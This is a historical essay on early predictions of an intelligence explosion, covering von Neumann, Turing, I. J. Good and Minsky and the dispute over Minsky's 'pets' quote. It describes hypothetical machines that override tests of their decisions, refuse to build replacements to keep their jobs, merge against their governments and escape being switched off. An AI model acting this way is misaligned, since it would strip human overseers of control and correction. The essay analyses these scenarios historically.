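# Early predictions that machines would surpass and displace humans: Good, Minsky and the intelligence explosion

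## What was predicted, and what came before it

Between the 1950s and 1970, several founders of computing and artificial intelligence (AI) predicted that machines would one day match human intelligence and soon afterwards far exceed it. They predicted that people would then live at the machines' mercy or no longer matter. The best-known version of the prediction came from the statistician I. J. Good, and the bluntest came from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky.

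Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician and statistician. According to a book passage on the reading site Bookmate, he served during the Second World War as chief statistician in the code-breaking team of Alan Turing, the logician whose 1930s work defined what a computing machine is. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good argued that a machine able to outdo every human intellect could also design better machines than people can.

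Minsky (1927–2016) co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where the journalist Brad Darrach interviewed him for the American magazine *Life*. Darrach (1970) reported in *Shaky, the first electronic person* that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being within three to eight years, and thought that people might later survive as its pets, if they were lucky. Many of the other researchers Darrach consulted estimated 15 years, but by his account all of them agreed that such a machine would come.

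### What computers could do in the 1960s

The machines of the period did little to justify this confidence. They did well on problems with fixed rules and a limited set of moves. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, mentions a 1956 program that could prove mathematical theorems. By 1970, according to Darrach, a checkers program could beat all but a few of the world's best players, and the chess program Mac Hack could beat some gifted amateurs. An MIT professor had written a banker's criteria for choosing shares into a program, which then picked the same share as the banker in 21 of 25 cases. The program used a method developed by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of Carnegie-Mellon University, which involved sorting a problem into a general category, searching only within that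 category, and accepting a solution that was good enough.

The most ambitious machine in Darrach's article was Shakey (Life spelled it "Shaky"), a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. It carried a video camera, a range finder and touch-sensitive antennae, and a computer in a nearby room did the processing. Darrach watched a scientist type an instruction to push a block off a platform. The robot rolled down the corridor, steering by the baseboards, and scanned one room after another until it found the platform in the fourth. The platform was a foot high, too high for the wheels, so Shakey pushed a ramp against it, straightened the ramp when only one corner touched, drove up and nudged the block over the edge. Darrach thought the task would challenge a lively four-year-old.

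The comparison overstates what Shakey could do. The robot could process about 100 words of written English, and no program of the time could handle a large vocabulary or learn by reading a book. Computers had trouble telling spoken words from noise. Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to make a computer understand nursery rhymes, and Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to convey that Mary had a little lamb but did not have it for lunch. In the same article, Minsky predicted that a machine would be able to read Shakespeare and play office politics by 1978.

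Hardware lagged as well. The largest standard computer on the market stored about 36 million bits, or 4.5 megabytes. Darrach cites an estimate that the human brain has a capacity of a trillion bits, nearly 28,000 times as much. Engineers were already planning a computer with that capacity, though.

The closest thing to a machine that improves machines was a project at Stanford. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had grown tired of writing a new program for every problem in chemistry, so they tried to give their computer general rules for writing such programs itself. Their first success was in only one branch of chemistry, but Lederberg took it as a sign that computers would be able to do the same in any field in the reasonably near future.

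Darrach wrote for a general readership, sometimes carelessly (he calls Turing "Ronald"), and he reported the researchers' hopes along with what he saw. He is therefore more likely to overstate the machines' abilities than to understate them. Yet even in his account, the forecast rested on an argument about where the technology was heading and hardly at all on what it could already do.

### Five claims in one

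That argument contains five claims and is easier to judge one claim at a time. Most of the subject's basic terms belong to one of the five.

1. Machines reach the human level. *Human-level AI* is a machine that can do the intellectual work of an ordinary person across the board, and not only in checkers or algebra.
2. They do not stop there. *Superintelligence*, now the usual word, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every field. Good's older term, *ultraintelligent machine*, sets a stricter standard: a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. *Takeoff* is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, fast or slow according to how long it takes.
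3. They improve themselves ever faster. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems improve the design of AI systems, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. An *intelligence explosion*, again Good's term, is a very fast rise in machine intelligence that this process drives. Much depends on the *returns to research*, written r: how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort put into it. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as efficient.
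4. People lose control. *Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off the AI systems that decide important matters. One argument for expecting it concerns *instrumental goals*, which a system pursues because they serve many other goals. Staying in operation and gaining resources are the standard examples.
5. People end as dependants, as redundant, or dead. *Obsolescence* is the middle case, in which neither the economy nor those who hold power need human work and decisions any longer.

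A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the next. A machine might reach the level of an ordinary person and stay near it for decades. Machines might also pass that level with human engineers making all the improvements at an ordinary pace, which would give superintelligence without an explosion. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reports that Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about the future of nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman intelligences would arrive soon and threaten the human status quo. But Drexler thought people could confine them and use their results safely, while Vinge thought confinement impractical. And people who had lost control might still live well if the machines in charge treated them kindly.

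The later steps could also happen without the earlier ones. Darrach describes how economic planners, generals and diplomats could hand their decisions over to computers bit by bit to save money and time. Humans could lose control this way without any machine redesigning itself. Human labour could also lose its value while a small group of people kept firm command of the machines. Most of the population would then be obsolete, although humanity as a whole would not have lost control.

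Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives each of the five claims an 80 per cent chance of being true, provided that the claims before it hold. The chance that all five are true is then 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so a reader who finds every step likely should still doubt the full sequence. But 33 per cent is only a lower limit for the final outcome, since people could end up dependent or redundant by one of the other routes.

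### Forerunners

The fear that machines would overtake people is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the discussion site Less Wrong, begins with the English writer Samuel Butler, who in 1863 expected machines to hold supremacy over the world. After 1945, mathematicians began to ask how this could happen.

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped shape the first electronic computers, asked a narrower question, whether a machine can build something more complicated than itself. Living things reproduce without loss, and over long stretches of evolution their complexity has risen. A machine seems at first unable to do the same. If machine A builds machine B, then A must hold a complete description of B, plus the equipment to read that description and carry it out. A should therefore be more complicated than B, and complexity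 should fall with every generation.

Von Neumann (1948), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, resolved the conflict with a design on paper. He modelled it on Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine once it receives a description of it. He imagined a reservoir in which about a dozen kinds of elementary parts float in large numbers. An automaton A, placed in this reservoir, builds whatever object an instruction describes. An automaton B copies any instruction. A control mechanism C makes A build the object and then makes B copy the instruction, puts the copy into the new object and releases it. Von Neumann called A, B and C together D. If an instruction that describes D is inserted into D, the resulting machine builds another D, gives it a copy of the instruction, and so reproduces itself. The design is not circular, because D is complete before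 anyone adds its description.

If the instruction describes D plus another automaton F, the machine builds F as well as reproducing itself. A chance change to the description of F alters this by-product but doesn't prevent reproduction, so the machine passes the change on to its copies, much as an organism passes on a harmless mutation. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a minimum level of complication can only build simpler automata, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even "construct higher entities".

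In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, John von Neumann argued that beyond a certain critical size, the building of automata by automata "can become explosive" if properly arranged, with each one producing others more complicated and more capable than itself. By "complication" he meant an object's power to do difficult things rather than how intricate it looks. He guessed that the threshold lay in the millions of elementary parts. ENIAC, the largest computing machine at the time, had about 20,000 vacuum tubes. He also admitted that the idea would stay vague until somebody defined complication correctly.

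According to lukeprog, von Neumann came very close here to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Von Neumann's wording does come close, but the theory behind it is more modest. He showed how a machine can build its equal, plus something extra, if it has the instructions. A larger or better product requires larger or better instructions, which in his scheme come either from outside or from random mutation, and mutation usually disables the machine. Nothing in the scheme makes later automata better at writing instructions than earlier ones. Good's argument starts from a machine that can design, an ability missing from von Neumann's threshold.

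Turing, by contrast, predicted the outcome but said very little about how it would come about. He gave Turing (1951), *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, as a talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio discussion programme produced in Manchester. He spoke of the intellectuals who would fear for their jobs if machines learned to think. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage people would have to expect them to take control, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

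Both of Turing's reasons concern learning, since a machine that never dies keeps what it has learned and machines that converse can share it. Neither reason requires a machine to design a better one, so his prediction that machines would surpass humans and people would lose control did not depend on the runaway self-improvement that later became central to the argument. He did not explain how people would lose control, a problem that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, took up in 1960.

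Histories of the idea often name a third forerunner, a single sentence in a memoir of John von Neumann, but it fits less well than its reputation suggests. Stanislaw Ulam, his friend and fellow mathematician, wrote the memoir after von Neumann's death, and many later writers who call the arrival of superintelligence "the singularity" trace the word to von Neumann through it. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The term comes from mathematics, where an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to almost any value, so nobody can extend a trend through it.

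Ulam's sentence does not mention thinking machines. It paraphrases one conversation from memory, and it comes directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might lose interest in abstract science. Vinge, who did more than most to popularize the term "singularity", noted that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. Technical change could become too fast for anyone to foresee even if people remained the most intelligent beings on Earth. Von Neumann's lectures of 1948 and 1949 are better evidence of what he thought about machines.

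## I. J. Good and the ultraintelligent machine

Good had the idea of a machine that designs better machines well before the 1965 paper that made it famous. When he introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in that paper, he cited three of his earlier pieces: a 1951 book review, a lecture published in 1959 and a 1962 book chapter. The review appeared in the same year as Turing's radio talk. The lecture and the chapter discuss the idea more fully and already contain most of the hopes and fears in the 1965 paper.

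### The "explosion" of 1959

Good (1959) reached the subject only on the last page of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture he gave for IBM in December 1958. According to *Irving John (Jack) Good*, a profile by the IEEE Computer Society, he was consulting there for a few weeks and evaluating the Perceptron. This was the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons that would learn to tell shapes apart. Good said that Rosenblatt seemed to have withdrawn all his theorems, and the first contribution he credited him with was choosing a good name. But he liked the general approach, because engineers might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.

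On the last page, Good argued that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could set it to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would then follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, but Good did not explain how to do this.

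Earlier in the lecture, Good had defined learning in a way that allows for self-improvement. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for achieving it learns if it modifies the procedure in the light of experience and tends to improve it. It shows "learning of type II" if it also improves its way of modifying the procedure, and there can be further types above that. For example, a chess player learns in the ordinary sense by studying lost games, and at type II by finding a better way to study them. Good did not connect these types with the intelligence explosion, which he described as one machine designing another.

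Good worried about how quickly very capable machines would arrive. He thought that no artificial brain would be really useful until it came near a "critical size", a phrase von Neumann had also used. There would then be very little time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones, a scenario later called a fast takeoff. He recommended putting more effort into simulating intelligence on the general-purpose computers of the day, partly as a safety measure, because partial successes there would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

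### From a lizard to a baby Newton

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a 1962 chapter in an anthology he helped to edit, Good addressed a question the lecture had left open, how to get to the first good machine. He argued that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form, so most of the work lay far below the human level. He concluded that the main problem was to match the latent intelligence of a small lizard, an animal "totally unable to play draughts". Programs of the time could already play draughts, so he evidently did not think skill at a game was the right goal.

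Good argued that if engineers could build a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence, they could probably build one with a baby's at many times the expense. A further small percentage increase in cost would get them "the baby Newton and better". They could then educate this machine, explain to it how it was built, and have it design a larger and much more economical successor. At that stage science would develop explosively, far faster than it ever had before.

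The ladder rests on the assumption that the time evolution took to reach each step is a rough guide to how hard that step is to engineer. Good did not defend this assumption, and he later changed his view of which step was hardest. In the 1965 paper he wrote that a baby's ability to become familiar with objects and speech sounds was more remarkable than anything later in its intellectual development. On that view, most of the struggle would go into building a machine with the intelligence of an ape. In both versions, the distance from there to genius is short.

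In an endnote to the 1962 chapter, Good gave a reason to doubt even that. A brain with more than a certain number of neurons, real or artificial, might run into organisational problems it could not overcome and become "mentally unbalanced", much as businesses and countries can grow too large. This could explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, but Good preferred other explanations. For instance, human neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals, and a bigger head might make people top-heavy. Neither limit would obviously apply to a machine.

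Good also took seriously the possibility that machine intelligence has a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that none exists. If there were one, people would have to settle for machines that were "fantastically useful" for retrieving information. These machines would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired compared with the work of gifted humans. The main hope for explosive development in the arts and sciences would then be specially bred men and women, who might themselves find a way through the ceiling.

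An editor of the anthology objected, in brackets at the end of the chapter, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor added that human scientists might also get clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example was psychical research, which was a poor choice, but the objection does not depend on it. If progress in a field depends on evidence that is hard to get, faster thinking will not help much.

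Good expected problems even if all went well. Major medical advances every month would cause overpopulation, and efficient robots would cause unemployment. The robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, which would be in constant contact with the robot bodies. The machines would need to offer useful political and economic advice to make up for the problems their existence created.

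### The argument of 1965

The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did little to support this claim. He remarked that such a machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "created by microbes and men" as well as those it created itself. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, thinks that Good had the nuclear arms race, pollution and war in mind, and that his work with wartime code-breaking machines encouraged him to hope a computer could rescue humanity. This is plausible, but Barrat presents the link with code-breaking as his own guess.

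Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than any human at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so he argued that such a machine could design even better ones. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and people would never need to make another invention.

Good's definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any human, but not strictly that it can design something better than itself. The natural way to fill this gap is to recall that people built the first machine, so a better designer ought to be able to improve on their work. That yields only one better machine. An explosion needs a long run of them, in quick succession and without a collapse in the size of the gains, and for this Good offered only the word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote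 a formal version of the inference, still credits Good with the basic argument and quotes the 1965 passage as its source in *The Singularity*.

Good's 1962 version of the argument assumed less in one respect. The machine that designs its successor in that version is a well-educated genius, perhaps no cleverer than the best human engineers, while the 1965 machine already surpasses all of them. The stronger assumption makes it more plausible that the machine could design a better one, but it also makes the first machine harder to build.

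Good answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that it would be uneconomical to build a machine with only ordinary intellectual abilities. But he thought it fairly probable that, if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost. He took Bowden's remark as a sign that even highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion.

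The economist C. F. Carter had estimated John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more. Using this as a unit, Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses (£100,000 trillion). He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, to build it. On these figures the machine would be worth a billion times the money spent on it, so even a tiny chance of success would justify the expense.

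The calculation only works if the machine is beneficial, and Good wrote that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He also asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle an ultraintelligent machine once it became obsolete. If the machine's value could be minus a megakeynes, the same arithmetic that justifies a long shot at building it would also justify spending heavily to avoid building a bad one, though Good did not draw that conclusion.

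### The docility proviso

In the paper's best-known sentence, Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Many people who quote the sentence leave out this condition. The website organism.earth, for example, ends it with a full stop after "need ever make". Barrat complains that books and essays on the subject frequently omit both the condition and the opening sentence about survival. Without the condition, Good seems to be announcing the end of all human problems. He is partly to blame, because in the conclusions of the same paper he repeated that the machine would be the last invention people need make, but left out the condition.

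The condition is also odd because Good expected the machine to tell its builders how to control it. A machine that gives honest and complete instructions for its own control is already cooperative, and people would need some way to recognise this before relying on those instructions, since a machine that was not docile might give them a method that did not work. The proviso is best read as a statement of what has to be true for things to go well, rather than a plan for making it true.

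### A theory of meaning as a route to the machine

Good spent only about four of the paper's roughly fifty pages on what the machine would be worth and what it might do. Most of the rest concerns memory and meaning. He believed the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. His contribution to that understanding was the "subassembly" theory, a variant of an idea the psychologist Donald Hebb published in 1949.

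Hebb had proposed that the brain represents things by *cell assemblies*. In Good's account, an assembly is made up of many neurons that can all be active within about half a second. It reverberates as a unit and damps the rest of the cortex, so that no other assembly can be very active at the same time. An assembly often stands for a word or a familiar phrase, and a sentence that takes ten seconds to say would be a sequence of about twenty assemblies.

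Good suggested that each assembly contains *subassemblies*, smaller groups of neurons with denser connections among themselves, which stay active for a while after the whole assembly has broken up. Some last a second and some several minutes, but ten seconds is typical. At any moment, then, the brain holds active subassemblies from many recent thoughts. Together with the current assembly and input from the senses, they determine which assembly comes next. Two ideas are associated if their assemblies have subassemblies in common.

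Good illustrated this with people who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. Suppose the reciter has one assembly for each of the ten digits. The assembly for 6 cannot by itself call up the next digit, because different digits follow 6 at different places. But after 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, the remains of six assemblies are active at once, each at a different stage of decay. If that sequence occurs only once in the digits the reciter knows, the combination is enough to pick out the next digit, 5.

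On this theory, long-term memory lies in the strengths of the connections between neurons. Each time a connection is used successfully, it has a small chance of becoming one step stronger. A connection left unused for a certain time has a small chance of weakening. This weakening accounts for forgetting and keeps the connections from all reaching full strength, which Good thought would be disastrous.

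Good included meaning in his theory because it saves space. Suppose any proposition can be worded in a hundred ways. A brain that stored each wording separately would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, links to record a single association between two propositions, but only one link if it stored their meanings instead. An artificial brain would be expensive, so its designers would have the same reason to save space.

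He also proposed a way to measure what a statement means to a particular listener. Let S be the run of assemblies that has just passed through the listener's brain, G the listener's general frame of mind, and H the statement. For every assembly A that might come next, compare the probability of A when the listener has been told H with its probability when he has been told that H is false:

log [ P(A | S, G, H) / P(A | S, G, not H) ]

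Suppose a woman has a 20 per cent chance of thinking next of an umbrella if she hears that it is raining, and a 2 per cent chance if she hears that it is not. The ratio is then 10. The meaning of the statement, to a first approximation, is the collection of such values for all A, S and G. Negating the statement changes the sign of every value. Good considered comparing the effect of hearing H with that of hearing nothing, but rejected this as a measure of meaning because somebody who already believed H would hardly react to it, and belief in a statement should have little to do with what it means.

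Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters in place of wires, alongside an ordinary computer for the more formal work. If the designers chose the network's parameters correctly, it could learn what words mean from reward and punishment, much as a child does, and nobody would have to solve the philosophical problems of meaning first. Good also thought that money could partly replace ingenuity. A well-designed machine of a billion components might be taught to become ultraintelligent, but a much more carelessly designed one of ten trillion components might do equally well.

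Good called the work speculative and offered no blueprint. The theory matters less to his forecast than its share of the paper suggests. It concerns how a machine might remember and understand, and has very little to do with how one machine would design another, so the argument for an explosion would be no weaker if the theory were wrong. Good hoped the theory would remain a contribution to psychology even if the first ultraintelligent machine had no neural network. The general approach of using neural networks has held up well. Barrat notes that they were later used for speech recognition, credit approval and robot control.

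### Merging machines and other remedies

Good's proposals for controlling the machines span more than twenty years and vary in seriousness. The oddest deals with a selfish machine that refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, as happens in a science-fiction story he mentions. Good had already considered this problem in 1962 and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. In 1965 he added that it could gradually "improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

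That would restart the explosion, but it would not help people control the machine. A machine that refuses to build its replacement has put its own interests above its instructions, and Good's remedy is to make it more powerful. He saw its selfishness as an obstacle to progress, but later writers would see the same behaviour as a warning, since it is an instance of the instrumental goal of staying in operation.

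Good recommended in his 1962 chapter that there should eventually be only one great machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He thought conflict could still be avoided if America and Russia each built one first. The two machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably" decide to connect themselves into one. If they communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Good called this a possible route to world government and added the slogan "Oracles of the world unite!"

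The joke leaves unclear why either machine would agree to merge if each aimed to serve its own government. If both merged against their governments' wishes, people would already have lost control. The United Nations would then be in charge of the merged machine only if the machine accepted its authority.

In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) again predicted an ultraintelligent machine, stressed both its promise and its dangers, and called for an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he justified the association by arguing that even if the chance of such a machine arriving soon was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. Good also argued that being ready to cut the power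 would not be a sufficient safeguard, mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation, and imagined a "zombie" society of machines without consciousness.

In the last of these proposals, from 1982, Good returns to the aim he had wanted to give the machines in 1959. In the passage lukeprog quotes, Good observes that the problems of philosophy are still far from solved after 2,500 years, and asks whether people must solve them before they can design an adequate ethical machine. He answers that they may not have to, because building an ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the problems "cannot be ruled out".

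This has the same weakness as the docility proviso. The builders would have to trust the machine's answers about ethics before they had finished making it ethical. This might work if the machine could answer questions but not act on its conclusions, or if people could check its reasoning step by step. Good raises the approach only as a possibility and does not recommend it.

### "Survival" or "extinction"

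Good may have changed his mind about the opening sentence of the 1965 paper. Barrat reports that when the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, the organisers asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Leslie Pendleton, Good's former assistant and close friend, remembered that he had changed his mind, found the biography among his papers and later gave Barrat a copy.

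In the text that Barrat prints, Good notes that his sentence about survival dates from the Cold War, and says that "extinction" may have been the right word. Countries compete with one another, so in his view nobody can stop the machines from taking control, and he compares people to lemmings.

The evidence for this is decent but thin. The IEEE Computer Society confirms the award, but the rest depends on one unpublished document, known through one writer. The society's published profile of Good doesn't mention extinction, but the omission proves little because the longer version carries a 1995 copyright. Virginia Tech, Good's university, reissued the paper in 2005 with an abstract that still begins with "survival", but this doesn't mean much either, since the reissue was a reprint.

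Barrat makes small mistakes. He writes that Good was born in 1915 and worked in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, while the IEEE Computer Society gives 1916 and Hut 8. He also dates IBM's request to evaluate the Perceptron to 1960, more than a year too late. These mistakes are a reason to check his dates, but they hardly suggest that he invented the passage he attributes to Good. He quotes it at length and explains its origin, so Good probably did write it.

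The change was also smaller than the swap of one word suggests. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and in 1965 he would not say whether the machine's value was positive or negative. By 1998 he seems to have lost his confidence that rivalry between nations would resolve itself. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to resolve it by joining together, but in 1998 he gave international competition as the reason nobody would be able to stop the machines.

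## Marvin Minsky and the remark about pets

Four years before the *Life* interview, Minsky set out his view of self-improving machines in an article for the September 1966 issue of *Scientific American*. The magazine reprinted a passage from it fifty years later in the column *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*. The article is much less well known than the interview, but it is better evidence of what Minsky believed because he wrote it himself.

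### What a program needs to improve itself

In the article, Minsky wrote that a program would need both at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and some ability to recognise an improvement when it found one before it could improve itself substantially. He saw no inherent reason why a machine could not have both. A program with a model of its own workings could apply its usual problem-solving methods to improving itself.

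A checkers program illustrates the two conditions. Suppose it has a description of how it scores positions, including the weight it gives to kings. It can change that weight, test the change by playing a few hundred games against its old version, and keep it if the new version wins clearly more than half. A program that tries to become a better scientist has no such quick test, since it may take years to find out whether its new ideas are better than its old ones. Outside games and similar problems, recognising an improvement is probably the harder condition to meet.

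Minsky thought the programs of 1966 were not quite smart enough to improve themselves, because they could only improve much simpler programs. He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to begin once people had devised programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

This partly fills a gap in Good's argument from the year before. Good started with a machine that outdoes every human and assumed it could also outdo itself. Minsky asked what would let a program work on something as complicated as itself. His conditions do not require the program to surpass people at anything else, so the process could start with a program far less capable than Good's ultraintelligent machine. But he gave no more reason than Good did to think that one improvement would keep leading to another.

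Minsky had a reason to expect rapid progress. *Marvin Minsky*, a collection of quotations copied from Wikiquote, includes a remark from his 1985 essay on alien intelligence that evolution needed a trillion "bird-years" to discover flight, while people needed only hundreds of person-years. The comparison shows that deliberate design can be far faster than natural selection, but not that a program can redesign itself faster than engineers can redesign it, which an intelligence explosion requires.

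The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke quoted more of Minsky's views in *The Mind of the Machine*, published in Playboy in December 1968. Clarke did not name his source, but it was almost certainly the same article, because his extract and the 1966 passage end with the same sentence. In Clarke's extract, Minsky expected that improving machines would begin to show what people call consciousness, intuition and intelligence. He found it hard to say how close this threshold was. He also thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop".

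Minsky was more guarded about whether people would keep control of the machines, and did not say what he expected. He wrote that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change what people do and hope for, whether or not people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to". Clarke called the last phrase "ominous" and complained that very few studies of the social effects of computers had faced up to it.

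### The *Life* article, in order

Darrach's interview, published on 20 November 1970, quotes Minsky as predicting that a machine would match an average human being within three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then begin to educate itself at "fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have powers that nobody could calculate.

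Education differs from the process Minsky described in 1966. A machine could read every book in a library without changing the way it learns, and its progress would slow once it ran out of useful books. The machine in this part of the forecast is closer to Turing's, which sharpened their wits by conversation, than to Good's, which designed their successors. Machines that design machines appear only later in Darrach's article.

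Minsky expected the first effects to be good. Computers could take over routine work and tedious low-grade thinking, and billions of people would be free to do mostly what they liked. Herbert Simon was less sure. He told Darrach that the work ethic might crumble too fast and leave masses of people with "the diseases of leisure".

Darrach then wrote that American telephone and power networks, airlines, mail, food distribution and large government offices already depended on computers and would be disrupted, or perhaps break down completely, without them. He expected this dependence to grow as planners, generals and diplomats handed over more decisions to machines, and he asked what guarantee people would have that the machines would consider their interests. Minsky answered that there was none unless people provided it, which would be hard because people cannot guarantee that even their own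 decisions serve their interests.

One possible safeguard was to program a supercomputer to test every important decision for its value to human beings. But Darrach wrote that an autonomous computer could presumably also write a program that overrode the test. It would need only enough creativity to get around a restraint, not malice. This is a problem for Good's 1959 proposal that people should give the machines the aim of serving human beings. However, a computer able to override an instruction may still have no reason to do so. Darrach suggested a reason a little later, when he imagined a computer in charge of the economy or nuclear defences that rated its own efficiency above its ethical obligation.

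Researchers at Project MAC, the MIT computing project where Minsky worked, reasoned that a computer able to program a computer would be followed fairly soon by one able to design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". Minsky was afraid that this process could get out of control. People could check on the machines occasionally, but the larger computers were already hard to monitor, and future ones might be far too complex to keep track of. When Darrach asked why people could not just unplug such a system, Minsky replied that a country would cripple itself by switching off the computers that ran its economy or its defences.

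Minsky and Papert concluded that researchers would have to solve the problem of control before anyone put computers in charge of systems essential to society. Minsky then described what would happen if they failed. Once computers had control, he said, people might never get it back, and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

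Minsky was therefore describing what might happen if computers gained control, which he and Papert wanted to prevent. Even then, people might become pets only if they were lucky. Minsky's estimate of three to eight years, given several pages earlier, was for a machine with average human intelligence, and he did not say how long such machines would take to gain control.

*Life* itself helped to separate the remark about pets from its condition. Its editors printed it in large type next to a photograph of Shakey and one of its makers, but left out the sentence about control, so somebody who only leafed through the magazine would have seen an unconditional prediction.

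The article ends by discussing how intelligent machines would affect human self-esteem. Darrach asked whether evolution in circuits had replaced evolution in living matter, and Minsky answered "And why not?", since he regarded the brain as a computer made of meat. But Minsky also said he had repeatedly warned the Pentagon, which paid for most AI research, that the field was moving into very dangerous territory. Darrach closed with Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, who said that in a conflict he would side with intelligent life, whatever medium it arose in.

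### Did Minsky say it?

That account depends almost entirely on Darrach, and the researchers he wrote about were furious with him. Muehlhauser (2016) collected their complaints in a study of old AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know how much to trust new forecasts.

The most serious complaint came from Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project. In Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, *Machines Who Think*, Raphael said Darrach had won the team's trust with his apparent sincerity and then described many things he had never seen. During Darrach's visit the team was switching computer systems and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael also said many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

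Darrach opened his article with a scene in which he followed Shakey down the corridor and watched it push a block off a platform, and he described his own goosebumps. If Raphael is right, Darrach did not witness that scene. He may have pieced it together from what the team told him, or he may have exaggerated what the robot could do. Daniel Crevier wrote in his 1993 history of AI that Shakey could barely negotiate straight corridors, whereas Darrach had claimed that a suitably equipped Shakey could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth.

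Muehlhauser lists the moon claim among the article's plain errors, along with the name "Ronald Turing" and the misspelling of Shakey. A reporter can get a name wrong and still record an interview accurately. The moon claim is more worrying because it makes the machine sound much more capable than it was, and a reporter willing to exaggerate a robot's abilities might also exaggerate a forecast.

Minsky denied making the forecast. According to McCorduck, he was so upset that he wrote a long rebuttal and denied quotations attributed to him. Crevier reports that when Minsky saw the "three to eight years" statement in print, he vehemently denied making it and issued a letter denouncing the article. In an interview for David Stork's 1997 edited book, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

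The timing of the first denial counts in his favour. If Crevier is right, Minsky objected as soon as the article appeared, before anyone could know that the forecast would fail, so he was not simply disowning a failed prediction. But he may have had other reasons to deny the remarks. The article portrayed him as promising far more than his laboratory could deliver, and as saying that the officials who paid for the research did not understand its dangers. Either would have been awkward for him, even if he had been quoted correctly.

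Minsky's later account of his views is less convincing than the denial. In the Stork interview, he recalled believing in "realism", which he summed up with the AI pioneer John McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years of hard work. Muehlhauser looked for earlier uses of the remark and found nothing like it from McCarthy before 1977 and no endorsement by Minsky before 1981. Minsky may have held this view in 1970, or he may have attributed his later caution to his younger self.

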